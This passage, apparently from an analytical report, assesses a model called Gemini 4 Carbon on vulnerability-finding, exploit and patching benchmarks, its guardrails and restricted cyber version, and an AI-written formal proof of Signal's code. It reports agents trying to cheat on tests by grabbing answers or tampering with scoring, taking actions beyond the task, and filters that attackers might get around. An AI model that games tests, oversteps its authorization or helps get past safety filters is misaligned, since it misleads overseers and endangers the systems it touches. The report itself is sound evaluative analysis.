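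Lee and colleagues couldn't test the newer Claude models fairly because they used them through Amazon's cloud service, where guardrails blocked the work. Google may have had the same problem, which would explain the two dashes in the first row of its table. If so, Carbon ranks first among the models Google could test, and Opus 5.5 might have scored higher.

The vulnerabilities in the benchmark come from public reports, so a model trained after their publication may have read about some of them. The skill does seem to carry over to unknown vulnerabilities, though. While building and running the benchmark, the researchers came across two new vulnerabilities in V8, and Google paid a $20,000 reward for one of them.

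### ExploitGym: turning a vulnerability into an exploit

*ExploitGym* (Wang, Schiller and colleagues, 2026) starts roughly where SEC-bench Pro ends. An agent gets the source code, a description of a vulnerability and an input that triggers it, and has two hours to develop a working exploit. The 898 tasks come from real vulnerabilities: 185 in V8, 193 in the Linux kernel and 520 in 161 other projects, including the video software FFmpeg. Seven of the authors work at Google, Anthropic or OpenAI, but the academic authors designed the benchmark.

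The researchers judge success by hiding a secret value that the agent can read only by running code with privileges it should not have. An AI judge also checks that the agent used the assigned vulnerability. This second check matters because agents often found another way in. Claude Mythos Preview retrieved the secret in 226 tasks, but only 157 of these counted. Defenders would also want to know about the other 69, because an unexpected way into a system is at least as worrying as the expected one.

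Those 157 successes, or 17 percent of the tasks, were the best result in the paper. GPT-5.5 had 120 and Gemini 3.1 Pro had 12. Together, all the tested models, including some given six hours per task, solved 239 different tasks. Carbon's 54.8 percent corresponds to about 492 tasks, more than twice that total.

The paper's main results come from programs with standard protections, such as memory randomization, switched off. When the researchers turned the protections back on and repeated the successful tasks, Mythos Preview fell from 157 successes to 45, GPT-5.5 from 120 to 21, and Gemini 3.1 Pro from 12 to none. Google's table does not show whether the protections were on for Carbon. If they were off, and Carbon kept the same share of its successes as Mythos Preview did, it would still have solved about 141 tasks with them on. That is 16 percent of the benchmark, down from 54.8 percent, but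 still serious because real computers normally have these protections.

ExploitGym gives a model credit only for successfully exploiting a vulnerability. Some of its 898 vulnerabilities may be impossible to exploit, and nobody knows how many, but a model gets no credit for correctly concluding that one of them is harmless. Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7 often gave up early after reaching that conclusion. Pogorelec describes the benchmark as a test of determining whether vulnerabilities can be exploited, which would be very useful to a team deciding what to patch first. Carbon's score of 54.8 percent is a measure of how often it can prove that a vulnerability is dangerous, and its failure to exploit one gives a hospital no reason to postpone the patch.

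### CWE-bench: repairing the code

Collinear AI, a company that builds tests and training data for AI developers, launched CWE-bench on 2 September with 100 tasks (Collinear AI, 2026). The tasks cover 54 types of weakness from the Common Weakness Enumeration, the catalog of software security weaknesses that gives the benchmark its name. They also cover all ten categories on a widely used list of the main security risks in web applications. CWE-bench is therefore more relevant to software such as a hospital's patient website than the other two benchmarks, which concentrate on browsers, operating systems and similar software.

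Collinear AI built its tasks by applying known types of vulnerability to well-known open-source programs, and it kept the tasks private so that models could not memorize the answers. A model's score is the share of tasks it solves on its first attempt, and an incomplete repair earns nothing. One task concerned access tokens, which keep a user logged in and which a program must be able to cancel, for instance after a theft. Three of four leading agents repaired the publicly documented ways of canceling a token but missed a new one that Collinear AI had added, so all three scored zero. This scoring is strict but realistic, because an attacker can exploit a single flaw that the programmer missed.

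Claude Fable 5 led at the launch with 47 percent, and every model failed the same 18 of the 100 tasks. Eight weeks later, Carbon scored 71 percent, which it could have reached without solving any of those 18. Google did not break the score down by task, so it is unclear whether Carbon can make repairs that no earlier model could or is just more reliable at repairs that earlier models sometimes made.

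How a benchmark judges repairs can matter more than which model it tests. *AI vulnerability patching has a grading problem* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes a Northwestern University study that tested AI agents on 112 real bugs from 84 open-source projects. The researchers checked whether each patch stopped the crash, then ran the tests that the project's programmers had written for the real fix. The newest Claude model's patches stopped the crash about 90 percent of the time but passed the programmers' tests only about 61 percent of the time.

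In one case, a patch for PHP stopped the crash by raising an error whenever the inputs looked unusual, which also broke requests that PHP is supposed to handle. The researchers called a patch that only blocks the crash "strictly worse than no fix at all", because it leaves the owner believing the problem is gone.

CWE-bench avoids the worst of this by giving no credit for partial repairs. But the Northwestern researchers also found that telling an agent how to build and test the code raised its success rate on C and C++ bugs by 20 points. Carbon led Astra by only three points on CWE-bench. Unless Google gave every model the same instructions and tools, that lead is very weak evidence of which model is better at patching.

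### What a user of the public model gets

Google ran the three benchmarks without guardrails, so the scores measure Carbon's unrestricted capabilities. That is the right way to judge how dangerous a model would be if misused, but it doesn't show how Carbon performs for subscribers.

The ExploitGym paper gives some idea of how much filters can change a model's results. Wang and colleagues ran their main experiments through the trusted-access programs of OpenAI and Anthropic, which switch off the companies' filters for approved research. GPT-5.5 solved 120 tasks under these conditions. When the researchers turned OpenAI's filters back on, it solved none, because the filters blocked every attempt to build an exploit, usually before the agent had taken a step.

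Google's filters may be looser or tighter than OpenAI's, and Google's table gives no scores for Carbon with them on. A subscriber who asks Carbon for exploits will probably get a result far below 54.8 percent. The filters will likely lower patching scores less, since a request to repair code seldom looks like an attack. A Fairwind partner with a less guarded version would come closer to the published scores, and so would a criminal who got around the guardrails. The test of OpenAI's filters doesn't show how hard that would be, because the researchers used their ordinary instructions and did not try to disguise their requests.

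It is also unclear how many of Carbon's safeguards Google removed for the tests. The trusted-access programs switch off filters but leave a model's trained refusals in place, and GPT-5.4 still declined 36 ExploitGym tasks for safety reasons. If Google switched off only Carbon's filters, some of the model's failures may have been refusals, and its scores may understate its ability. If Google tested a version without refusal training, the scores are for a model that no customer has.

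### Why the three scores do not multiply

Carbon's scores on the three benchmarks cannot be multiplied to find the share of vulnerabilities it can take all the way from discovery to a patch, because the benchmarks are not steps in one process. The product of 0.882, 0.548 and 0.710 is 0.34, but the true share could be higher or lower.

The benchmarks use different vulnerabilities. CWE-bench covers 54 types of weakness in various open-source programs, while SEC-bench Pro covers two browsers and the Linux kernel. Carbon's success at repairing a faulty permission check on a website is weak evidence that it could repair a memory error it found in Linux. The benchmarks also give the model different starting information. For example, ExploitGym provides an input that triggers the vulnerability, while SEC-bench Pro requires the model to produce one.

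Even if all three benchmarks used the same vulnerabilities, multiplying the scores would work only if success at one step didn't affect the chance of success at the next. Suppose a model can find 80 of 100 vulnerabilities in the booking program and can patch 70 of the 100 when told where they are. Multiplying gives 56. But if the vulnerabilities that are easy to find are also easy to patch, the model could find and patch all 70. If the 20 it misses are all ones it could have patched, the total falls to 50. The two scores are consistent with any total from 50 to 70.

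The multiplication should not include exploitation, because programmers can, and often do, patch a vulnerability without building an exploit for it. A model with a low score on ExploitGym could therefore still repair code.

Measuring the share of discovered vulnerabilities that end up patched would require a test that follows the same vulnerabilities through every step. The test would give the model a large program and no hints, then count the vulnerabilities it found, its false alarms, and the patches that the program's developers accepted. This would be more useful to defenders than the three existing scores combined.

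### Google's own tests

Google also reported results from tests that it or its subsidiaries designed. These tests are closer to a defender's everyday work, but Google gave much less detail about them.

In Google's internal tests, Carbon succeeded at writing secure code more than twice as often as Argon. This could eventually matter more than any improvement in patching, because secure code has no vulnerability to patch later. Google gave the ratio but not the two success rates. Argon's rate must have been below 50 percent, but the rates could have been 4 percent for Argon and 9 percent for Carbon, or 45 percent and 95 percent. A company could let a model with a 95 percent success rate write code under light supervision, but it would have to check nearly everything if the rate were 9 percent.

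The Chrome team found Carbon more than ten times better at producing high-quality patches than another lab's large frontier model. Google did not name the lab or the model. If "better" refers to the share of patches that were good enough, the other model succeeded less than 10 percent of the time. Such a large gap is hard to reconcile with the results on CWE-bench, where Astra and Opus 5.5 scored within four points of Carbon.

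Several things could explain the ratio. Chrome's code may be much harder to repair than the programs in CWE-bench, or the Chrome team may have set a very high standard. Google may have compared Carbon with an older model. The rival model may also have refused the work because of its guardrails, as some rivals did on a Chrome test in July. None of these would make the result false, and the Chrome team has good reason to want patches that work. But the ratio doesn't show that Carbon is ten times better than its competitors at patching software in general.

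The result also doesn't show how much Google's models had improved since September, when the Chrome team said Gemini 3.8 Flash Cyber produced 2.6 times as many correct patches as the best commercial models. The two comparisons used different baseline models and described success differently, so the increase from 2.6 times to more than ten times could be largely due to a weaker baseline.

Google's subsidiary Wiz reported that Carbon led its benchmark for web penetration testing. This usefully adds to the outside benchmarks because much of what hospitals and clinics need to protect is on the web. However, Pogorelec's account gives Carbon's rank but not the scores, so the lead could be as small as a single task.

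### How safely the model behaves

Defenders who let Carbon work on their code give it access to files and the ability to run commands. The model could then do damage on its own or because an attacker tricked it. Google published several results on these risks, and nearly all were better than Argon's.

**Prompt injection.** In a benchmark of these hidden-instruction attacks from the AI security company Gray Swan, none succeeded against Carbon, compared with 0.7 percent against Argon. Carbon's true rate could still be above zero, and the fewer attacks the benchmark included, the higher that rate could be. Pogorelec and Constantin report the rates but not the number of attacks.

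Argon's result of 0.7 percent means it was tested on at least 134 attacks, because one success in 133 would round to 0.8 percent. If Google tested both models on the same attacks, that minimum applies to both.

The rest is simple probability. If each attack has a chance *p* of success, the chance that *n* independent attacks all fail is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The highest plausible value of *p* is the one that makes this chance 5 percent, which works out at roughly 3 divided by *n*:

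| Attacks, none successful | Highest plausible success rate |
|---|---|
| 134 (the minimum) | 2.2% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% |
| 10,000 | 0.03% |

If the test used only 134 attacks, the difference between the models would be a single attack, and Argon would have had nearly a 40 percent chance of a perfect score on another set of the same size. With 1,000 attacks, that chance would be about one in a thousand, and the improvement would be beyond reasonable doubt. The result is good news for defenders, but how good depends on the number of attacks, which should be reported with the score.

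The calculation also assumes that future attacks will resemble those in the benchmark. Real attackers change methods when the old ones fail, so even 10,000 failed attacks would not rule out a new method that works every time.

Terminal-Bench 4.0 tests agents on tasks that they carry out by typing commands. Carbon tried to cheat in 0.4 percent of cases, by getting hold of the answer or interfering with the scoring, and never succeeded.

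Attempts to cheat are more informative than successful cheating, because success also requires a flaw in the test. A security team would prefer an agent that does not look for shortcuts to one that looks and fails to find any. In the Northwestern study of patches, one agent read a settings file that pointed to the correct answer and then made exactly the same changes. Another found an earlier related fix in the project's history and copied it almost line for line, which the researchers considered reasonable for a programmer. Cheating is not always easy to distinguish from using what is available, so a count of cheating depends on where the tester draws the line.

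**Unwanted actions.** Google monitors its models while its own programmers use them. With Carbon, serious misalignment alerts, which warn that a model may be acting against its developers' intentions, fell by almost 80 percent. This would be strong evidence of better behavior only if there were many alerts to begin with, since a drop from five to one could be luck. Alerts could also have fallen because Google's staff gave the two models different work, or because Carbon wrote less about its intentions.

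Google reported a 26 percent reduction in actions that went beyond the task, a smaller improvement than the drop in alerts. Such actions matter particularly in security work, where a tester who has permission to attack one hospital's website may be breaking the law if the agent moves on to a supplier's. "Under-service", which seems to mean doing less than the user asked, fell by 29 percent. The fall in both is encouraging, because a model can easily avoid overstepping by doing very little. Carbon also made about half as many unsupported claims as Argon, which should save defenders some of the time they spend checking vulnerabilities that don't exist.

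### Google's cyber threshold and outside evaluations

Carbon does not appear to have a published rating against the critical capability level for cyberattacks in Google's *Frontier Safety Framework*. Google's October safety report assesses Argon, and it would be a mistake to apply its conclusions to a stronger model.

Carbon very probably reached the lower alert threshold, because Gemini 3.1 Pro had already reached it. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 12 tasks in the ExploitGym paper, and Carbon solved about 492 in Google's test. The comparison is rough, partly because the ExploitGym paper does not mention that Google's filters were switched off for the older model, but different settings are unlikely to explain a fortyfold increase.

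Whether Carbon also reached the critical level is much less certain. The benchmarks don't measure this, because Google defines the level by the harm an attacker could do with a model's help, and most of the tasks involve a single vulnerability in a test environment. The general release doesn't show that Carbon is below the critical level, since a model at that level may also go on sale. If Google published a rating, defenders would know whether it thinks its guardrails are all that prevents Carbon from giving attackers serious help.

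An evaluation by a government body could help to fill this gap, but Google's published scores for Carbon include no result from CAISI or the UK AI Security Institute. All three security scores come from Google's own runs. That doesn't make them unreliable. Carbon is now on sale, so other researchers can repeat at least the two academic benchmarks, though they would need Google's permission to run them without the guardrails.

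Artificial Analysis tested Carbon itself and gave it a score of 59 on its index. But the index combines results from many kinds of work, so the score is weak evidence of how useful the model is to a security team.

Besides Claude Fable 5.2, Google's Gemini 4 Neon has since passed Carbon on that index. Neon scored 61 on an updated version, but the update may account for part of the increase over Carbon's score, since Opus 5.5 also gained a point between versions.

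Neon has also overtaken Carbon at finding vulnerabilities, scoring 90.5 percent on SEC-bench Pro, and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Sol has matched Carbon with a score of 88.3 percent. On patching, Neon scored 70.7 percent and Carbon 71.0, but Neon took a revised version of the test, which *CWE-bench v2* (Gonzalez, 2026) introduced six days after Google published Carbon's score. Opus 5.5 scored almost the same on both versions, so they may be about equally difficult. If they are, Neon and Carbon are about equally good at patching. Google's table for Neon has no ExploitGym score, so it does not show whether Neon has also overtaken Carbon at building exploits, where Carbon's lead over its rivals was largest.

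## 10 November 2026 onward: general release and what stayed restricted

Google put Gemini 4 Carbon on general release on 10 November, thirteen days after announcing it. From then on, paying customers could use Carbon with guardrails, while vetted defenders could get a more permissive version, Gemini 4 Carbon for Cyber. On the same day, Google DeepMind published a computer-checked proof about the code that encrypts messages in the Signal app. *Google Widens Gemini 4 Carbon Access After AI Agents Verify Signal Code* (Kovacs, 2026) reported that agents running on Carbon had written the proof.

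### Who could use Carbon, and at what price

Developers could use Carbon through Google's paid API, in AI Studio or Android Studio, and businesses could select it in Gemini for Business. Consumers needed Google AI Ultra, which costs $99.99 or $199.99 a month depending on usage limits, according to Google's subscription page. Subscribers got Carbon in the Gemini app, in Antigravity and in Search's AI Mode. Keverenge noted that AI Mode offered Carbon only to adults with a personal account in a supported country, with a daily limit.

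Google gave no date for bringing Carbon to cheaper plans, although it had offered Argon to AI Pro subscribers as soon as that model went on general release. Google probably held Carbon back from these plans because of the cost of running it rather than for safety, since a developer could already pay for a handful of requests without a subscription.

Scientists could also apply for six months of free access to Carbon and Argon through Antigravity's highest usage tier, according to EconoTimes' *Google Broadens Gemini 4 Carbon Access With Researcher Program*. Google would select applicants based on their eligibility and its own capacity. A university malware researcher could apply, but would presumably get the ordinary Carbon with its guardrails.

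Carbon kept the introductory prices Google had announced in October, $2 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens. Google now said they would double to $4 and $20 after 30 November. Cached input, text the model has already processed and stored, cost 95 percent less than other input, according to Newzroom dot Africa's *Google makes Gemini 4 Carbon available to developers and enterprises* (2026).

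That discount is useful in security work, where a team may run a model over the same code many times. Suppose the dental clinics' booking program is one million tokens long, and its programmers scan it ten times, with 100,000 tokens of output each time. At November's prices, the ten scans would cost $30 without the discount. With it, they would cost $12.90, made up of $2 for the first reading, ten cents for each of the other nine, and $10 for the output. At December's prices, the discounted scans would cost $25.80, and an attacker would pay no more than that for the same work.

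Carbon also uses more tokens than Argon because it explores problems at greater length and checks its own work, so each task costs more at the same price per token. Google still recommended Argon for most programming and office work, but said Carbon came first on three outside benchmarks of coding, research and office automation at less than half the cost per task of the next best rival. If Google calculated those costs at the introductory prices, the price increase on 1 December would remove most of that advantage.

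Where Carbon would run was a bigger problem for some defenders than its price. Newzroom dot Africa pointed out that African customers did not know whether Carbon would run in a nearby data center or abroad. A hospital that must keep patient records within its own country would need to know this before using the model on a live system.

### What Google reported from its first users

In October, Google promised to gather feedback from defenders and improve the guardrails before the wider release. According to Newzroom dot Africa's summary, the results Google published on 10 November came from three teams, all part of Google or its subsidiary Wiz.

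The first team runs Project Fortify, Google's internal system for scanning code, triaging the findings and repairing the flaws. With Carbon, the team reported 100 percent recall on scanning, meaning the scan found every vulnerability in the benchmark, and 95 percent precision on triage, meaning 95 percent of the findings accepted as real were real.

Fortify could still miss many vulnerabilities despite those two figures, because they don't measure how many real ones triage rejects. Suppose a program contains 40 vulnerabilities, and a scan produces 400 warnings that include all 40. The scan's recall is 100 percent. If triage then accepts 20 of the warnings, and 19 of them are real, its precision is 95 percent, but it has rejected 21 real vulnerabilities. Google would have to publish the recall of triage to rule this out. The benchmark is also Google's own, and perfect recall on it means only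 that Carbon found every vulnerability Google already knew about.

Google's cloud vulnerability team used Carbon to build exploits for two bugs, showing that an attacker could take advantage of both. The team then raised their severity ratings to critical. Writing exploits can help defenders in this way because programmers usually repair critical flaws first, and a bug that looks harmless may wait for months. Google withheld the details until the affected software's makers had time to act. At Wiz, teams in the Scan for Good initiative used Carbon to find previously unknown vulnerabilities in under two hours.

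All of this concerns what Carbon can do, not what its guardrails wrongly blocked or let through, and none of it is feedback from an outside defender. Newzroom dot Africa reported no change to the guardrails and wrote that those for dual-use security tasks "remain unclear". A programmer at the booking company would have to find out by trial and error which requests Carbon refuses. An attacker can do the same, so keeping the rules secret gives only limited protection. Google could have reported how many harmless requests its filters stopped on 28 October and how many on 10 November without telling attackers how the filters work.

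### Carbon for Cyber

Google had given vetted defenders Argon with no cyber guardrails, according to *Google says Gemini 4 Argon can find and patch critical software flaws* (Zorz, 2026) and *Google Launches Gemini 4 Argon With Guardrail-Free Access for Vetted Defenders* (Kovacs, 2026). Carbon for Cyber continues this division between a public model and a more permissive one, though "more permissive" does not necessarily mean that Google removed every restriction.

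Fairwind's published terms and Google's descriptions of its public models give a fair idea of what each version is for:

| | Gemini 4 Carbon | Gemini 4 Carbon for Cyber |
|---|---|---|
| Users | Paying developers and businesses, AI Ultra subscribers, selected researchers | Internal security staff at organizations that Google has vetted |
| Ordinary secure coding and patching | Yes | Yes |
| Authorized attack tests, reverse engineering, malware analysis | Guardrails may refuse | Yes, for defense or academic research |
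| Attacks without the owner's permission | No | No |

The third row shows the difference a defender would notice. If the network of nine hospitals finds a bug in its patient website, the public Carbon will probably write a patch but may refuse to build an exploit. The security team could use Carbon for Cyber to build one and see how urgent the bug is, much as Google's cloud team did with its two bugs.

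Google relies on guardrails to stop people from using the public Carbon for the attacks in the fourth row. For Carbon for Cyber, it relies mostly on vetting users.

For thirteen days, Fairwind's chosen partners had a model that attackers could not buy. Since general release on 10 November, both sides have been able to buy Carbon, and the partners' main advantage has been that their version refuses less. An attacker who gets around the public model's guardrails would gain much of that advantage. Telecompaper's *Google offers Japan early access to AI cyber defence tools* describes Carbon for Cyber as having "enhanced cybersecurity capabilities", which might mean extra training or just fewer refusals. If Google did train it further, defenders would keep some of their lead even when the public guardrails fail.

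The partners may soon replace Carbon for Cyber. In November Google promised them a cyber version of Gemini 4 Neon, which is slightly better than Carbon at finding vulnerabilities. Security teams will welcome a better model, but they will have to test each replacement before they can rely on it.

The number of organizations this concerns is unclear. Google said on 13 October that it was adding hundreds of partners, but on 29 October the German site KIberblick still gave Google's September total of more than 650. The new partners may not have joined by then, or Google may not have updated its figure.

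### The offer to Japan

In November Google Cloud offered early access to Carbon for Cyber and CodeMender to Japanese government agencies, financial institutions and operators of critical infrastructure. Telecompaper reported that the offer was part of a broader initiative to strengthen Japan's cybersecurity. "Early access" must refer to the permissive version, because no one needs early access to the public Carbon.

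Fairwind had given priority to much the same kinds of organization in September, but an offer to a whole country could also help them divide the work. A bank, its telephone company and the ministry that supervises them use a lot of the same software. If they join at the same time, they can agree on who examines each program and who reports its flaws to the maker, instead of all finding the same flaws. That would work less well if each organization had to pass Google's background check separately and some waited months longer than others.

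In August it was still unclear whether a foreign government could be a trusted partner under the US government's testing framework, but Google could offer its own product to Japan without an answer to that question.

The US government could still use export controls to interrupt access, as it did with two Anthropic models in June. A Japanese bank that relied on Carbon for Cyber to make urgent repairs would be wise to keep another tool ready.

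### A proof instead of a search

CodeMender and Fairwind help defenders find vulnerabilities and patch them one at a time. By contrast, *Formal Verification of Signal’s Protocol with Gemini* (Kohli and Chaudhuri, 2026) announced an attempt to show that libsignal, the code library Signal uses to encrypt messages, was free of a certain kind of vulnerability.

Formal verification means stating exactly what a program must do, or must never do, and then proving mathematically that it complies. For the booking program, the statement might be that any record it returns, for any possible request, belongs to the patient who is logged in. A proof covers every request, while a tester can try ten thousand and miss the one that breaks this rule.

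The exact statement is called the specification, and the proof is only as useful as the specification. A booking program that never returned any records would satisfy the rule above. A program that protected the records but displayed everyone's appointments on its front page would also satisfy it, because the rule does not mention appointments. *DeepMind AlphaProof Code* (Ganglani, 2026) therefore objects to the popular idea that Google had proved Signal free of bugs. The proof shows that no bug in the code it covers can break the chosen rules, but the code might still crash or waste memory.

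Google DeepMind's system, AlphaProof Code, grew out of AlphaProof, which reached silver-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2024. Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues (2026) describe in *AlphaProof Code* how it divides the work:

1. Researchers and AI models turn Signal's security goals into specifications in Lean, a programming language for mathematical proofs. Human experts review every specification.
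2. A second set of definitions describes what each instruction does on a 64-bit ARM processor, the type in most phones.
3. Agents running on Carbon try to prove that the compiled program meets the specifications.
4. Lean's kernel, a small program that checks each logical step, accepts or rejects the proof.

The second step lets the proof cover the machine code that a processor runs. Most earlier work on protocols like Signal's covered only the design, according to VPNLab.io's *DeepMind AI formally verifies Signal's encryption code* (2026). A proof about the design would miss any mistakes introduced by the programmer who implements it or by the compiler, which translates the programmer's code into machine instructions.

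The agents wrote about 6.5 million lines of proof, according to the paper, though a short description of the announcement gives "over three million". *Шифрование Signal прошло математическую проверку Google. Но вопросы к безопасности остались* (Antipov, 2026) puts the code they analyzed at only 560 kilobytes.

A commenter on *Formal Verification of the Signal Protocol Using AI* (Schneier, 2026) asked who was going to read it all. Nobody has to, because Lean's kernel checks the proof. It rejects a false step whether the agent made an error or was looking for a shortcut. People do have to trust about 26,000 lines of specifications and processor definitions, or one line for every 250 lines of proof, and a mistake there could make a valid proof misleading. The agents also marked about 1 percent of the codebase for human experts to examine more closely.

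This way of working suits AI models well. When Carbon reports a vulnerability, someone has to check whether it is real, and when it writes a patch, someone has to check what else the patch breaks. A proof can be checked automatically, so the model's reliability hardly matters. The human effort moves to the specification.

### What the agents proved about Signal

Suppose a doctor and a patient exchange messages on Signal. Their phones first agree on a secret key through an exchange called PQXDH. A second mechanism, the Triple Ratchet, then keeps changing the keys as messages pass between them. The proofs cover both mechanisms and establish these guarantees, under certain assumptions:

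- **Confidentiality:** someone who intercepts the messages cannot read them.
- **Authentication:** an outsider cannot pass off a message as the doctor's.
- **Forward secrecy:** a thief who steals the current keys in June cannot use them to decrypt messages intercepted in May.
- **Post-compromise security:** if the thief loses access to the phone, the changing keys eventually shut him out of new messages too.
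- **Handshake secrecy:** the first shared key stays secret, even from an attacker who records the exchange now and has a quantum computer years later.

The team used a symbolic proof for the last guarantee, which covers a quantum attacker, and computational proofs for the others, which cover attackers with ordinary computers, according to EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Uses AlphaProof Code to Verify a Compiled Signal Harness*. A symbolic proof assumes that nobody can break the encryption without the key. A computational proof is more realistic because it treats the attacker as a program with limited computing power and puts an upper bound on its chance of success. The evidence of security is therefore stronger for ordinary attackers than for quantum ones.

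The agents found no new vulnerabilities in the code they covered. To check that the specifications weren't so weak that any code could pass, the researchers put two long-fixed Signal bugs back into test copies. AlphaProof Code proved that each faulty copy broke one of the security rules. Two bugs are a small sample, and the researchers knew about both beforehand, but the result shows that the rules can distinguish some bad code from good.

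It also shows that the method is dual-use. A proof that a program is insecure points to a vulnerability, which an attacker could use as a starting point. A proof that a program is secure is much less useful to an attacker. If the specification and assumptions are right, even a much better model than Carbon will not find a way to break the guarantee, so defenders don't need a head start on the attacks it rules out.

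The project took four weeks, so Google's researchers must have begun by 13 October, more than two weeks before Google announced Carbon. They had probably been using the model for some of that time, which is another sign of how far Google's staff were ahead of the first outside defenders.

### What the proof leaves out

The agents verified a small command-line program, built for the purpose, that uses libsignal to set up a conversation between two people and exchange messages. They did not verify the Signal app or all of libsignal. The researchers compiled the program for Linux from version 0.105.4 of the library. They expect the results to hold for the Android and iPhone apps only if those apps run the same protocol code unchanged. When Signal's programmers change that code, someone will have to check the proof again and perhaps repair it.

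The proof doesn't cover group chats, the use of one account on several devices, or key generation, the step in which a phone produces the random numbers behind its keys. Omitting key generation is significant because an attacker who can guess a key doesn't need to break anything else. The proof also excludes side channels, which are clues a device leaks through its timing or power use, and assumes that the basic cryptographic methods underneath Signal are sound.

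VPNLab.io adds that the result reveals nothing new about WhatsApp, which adopted the Signal protocol years ago but has its own software. Some headlines implied that it did. A proof about encryption also doesn't protect a doctor whose phone has spyware, because the spyware can read messages after the phone decrypts them.

Within these limits, the work is an advance. According to VPNLab.io, Google DeepMind said that nobody had formally verified the implementation of a widely deployed cryptographic protocol before, by any method. The paper makes the more careful claim that these are the first proofs to connect such a protocol's security guarantees to its unmodified code. The work also drew on earlier verification of Signal done without AI. Ehren Kret, the chief technology officer at Signal, said that the proofs had made his team more confident in the code. Google DeepMind published the specifications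 and proofs, so outside experts can run Lean's kernel and look for mistakes in the 26,000 lines that the kernel cannot check.

The method is still too expensive for most defenders. Google told Wired that the method needs a great deal of computing power, and Swarat Chaudhuri, one of the researchers, said there was "a long distance to go" before it could cover all the world's software. Signal was also an unusually good place to start because cryptographers had spent years defining what its protocol should guarantee. The company behind the booking program has probably never written such a definition, and its programmers would have to do so before an agent could begin a proof.

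## Whether thirteen days gave defenders a head start

No defender had Gemini 4 Carbon for more than thirteen days before everyone else could buy it, and those Google admitted later had less time. A hospital that joined on 6 November had four days. A security team can find many vulnerabilities in that time, but patching them usually takes longer, and installing the patches everywhere takes longer still. For most software, the restricted release could shorten the dangerous period but not remove it.

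### Thirteen days on the calendar

Suppose the company behind the dental clinics' booking program received Carbon on 28 October and started work at once. Published figures give a rough timetable:

| Step | Time | Basis | Done by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find the vulnerability | Two hours | Wiz's searches with Carbon | 28 October |
| Confirm it and draft a patch | Minutes | Google's claim for CodeMender | 28 October |
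| Check, correct and release the patch | Two weeks | Anthropic's average for serious flaws that Mythos Preview found | 11 November |
| Install the patch at every clinic | 45 days | Customary wait before researchers publish details | 26 December |

Finding and confirming the flaw fit easily. The patch misses general release by a day, and the clinics are still installing it at Christmas.

Even this timetable is optimistic. The two-week average that Anthropic gave in May can only cover flaws that had been patched by then, which were 75 of the 530 serious open-source flaws it had reported. The average will rise as the slower patches arrive. The 45 days is a convention meant to give users time to update, and some clinics will take longer.

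The head start still shortens the time the slowest clinic is in danger by about a quarter. If an attacker with the public Carbon needs ten days to find the flaw and build an exploit, that clinic is in danger for 36 days, from 20 November to 26 December. If the company had received Carbon on 10 November with everyone else, the clinic would have been in danger for 49 days, until 8 January.

The benefit shrinks if the attacker learns from the patch. In the first half of 2026, the security firm CrowdStrike studied attacks on vulnerabilities with a published proof of concept, a demonstration that an attack works. It found that 88 percent of the exploitation it observed came within 48 hours of publication, according to Rob Smith (2026), in *The Collective Cyber Defense letter wrote your next vendor questionnaire*. A patch reveals less than a proof of concept, but it shows attackers where to look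 for the vulnerability. If an attacker used the 11 November patch to build an exploit in two days, the slowest clinic would be in danger for 43 days, only six fewer than with no head start.

A thirteen-day head start helps a company much more if it runs its software on its own servers. It can install a patch as soon as its programmers approve it, without waiting for users to update their computers. Browser makers can patch almost as quickly because most copies of a browser update automatically. Large technology companies, including Google, are therefore the defenders best placed to use a short head start.

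### What Glasswing's partners found and what maintainers patched

Project Glasswing had been running for seven months by November, so it offers better evidence than Carbon's thirteen days. In roughly the first month, Anthropic and its about 50 partners found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities rated high or critical. Cloudflare, which carries and protects web traffic, found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them rated high or critical. The later total of 129,000 verified flaws comes from a survey of only some partners, according to The Hacker News' *Anthropic Expands Claude Access for Vetted Cyber Teams* (2026), and Anthropic expected the true impact to be at least five times higher.

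Neither total comes with a count of patches, but individual partners gave some encouraging figures. In its tests of Mythos Preview, Mozilla discovered 271 flaws in Firefox 150 and repaired them. With Claude Opus 4.6, it had found fewer than a tenth as many in Firefox 148. A release from Palo Alto Networks contained more than five times as many patches as usual.

Anthropic has published much fuller numbers for its own scans of open-source software. It reports flaws to maintainers, the people who look after a project, many of them volunteers. Coopersmith (2026), in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*, recorded how many flaws Anthropic had reported by May and how many of them had patches, and Anthropic (2026) gave the November figures:

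| | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Suspected vulnerabilities | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Known to have a patch | 97 | 629 |
| Share of reported flaws with a patch | 6% | 12% |

Maintainers released 532 patches across hundreds of projects in those 164 days, an average of about 42 every thirteen days. Anthropic counts a flaw as patched once maintainers release a fix, whether or not anyone has installed it.

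Human review is the slowest step before a flaw is reported. Six outside security firms reproduce each suspected flaw, judge its severity and write to the maintainer. By November they had reviewed 6,376, and Anthropic had sent another 3,225 directly to maintainers, leaving roughly 28,000. Even if none of those reviews predate Glasswing's start in April, the firms would need another two and a half years to finish the rest at the same pace.

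The security writer Bruce Schneier objected in May, writing of the flaws that "almost none of them has been patched" (Schneier, in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*). He also thought there was "something fishy" about the data and complained that Anthropic would not release details. Anthropic's best reply was that most reports were still within the 90 days maintainers customarily get before a flaw is made public, and that some projects patch flaws without announcing it. It expected many more patches soon. The share of reported flaws with a known patch doubled by November, but seven out of eight still had none, so Schneier's main point has held up well.

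Patrick Garrity of VulnCheck, a company that sells information about vulnerabilities, gives a much lower count of 217 fixes, only 15 more than in September, in *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026). Poireault (2026) repeats it in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*. Their figure comes from Anthropic's public list of individual findings, while Anthropic's own summary count rose from 421 to 629 over the same two months. The list withholds a flaw's details until its disclosure period ends, which may explain part of the gap, but Anthropic ought to reconcile the two counts. Garrity also compares the 217 fixes with all 37,966 suspected flaws, although maintainers had heard about only 5,087 of them and could hardly have fixed the others.

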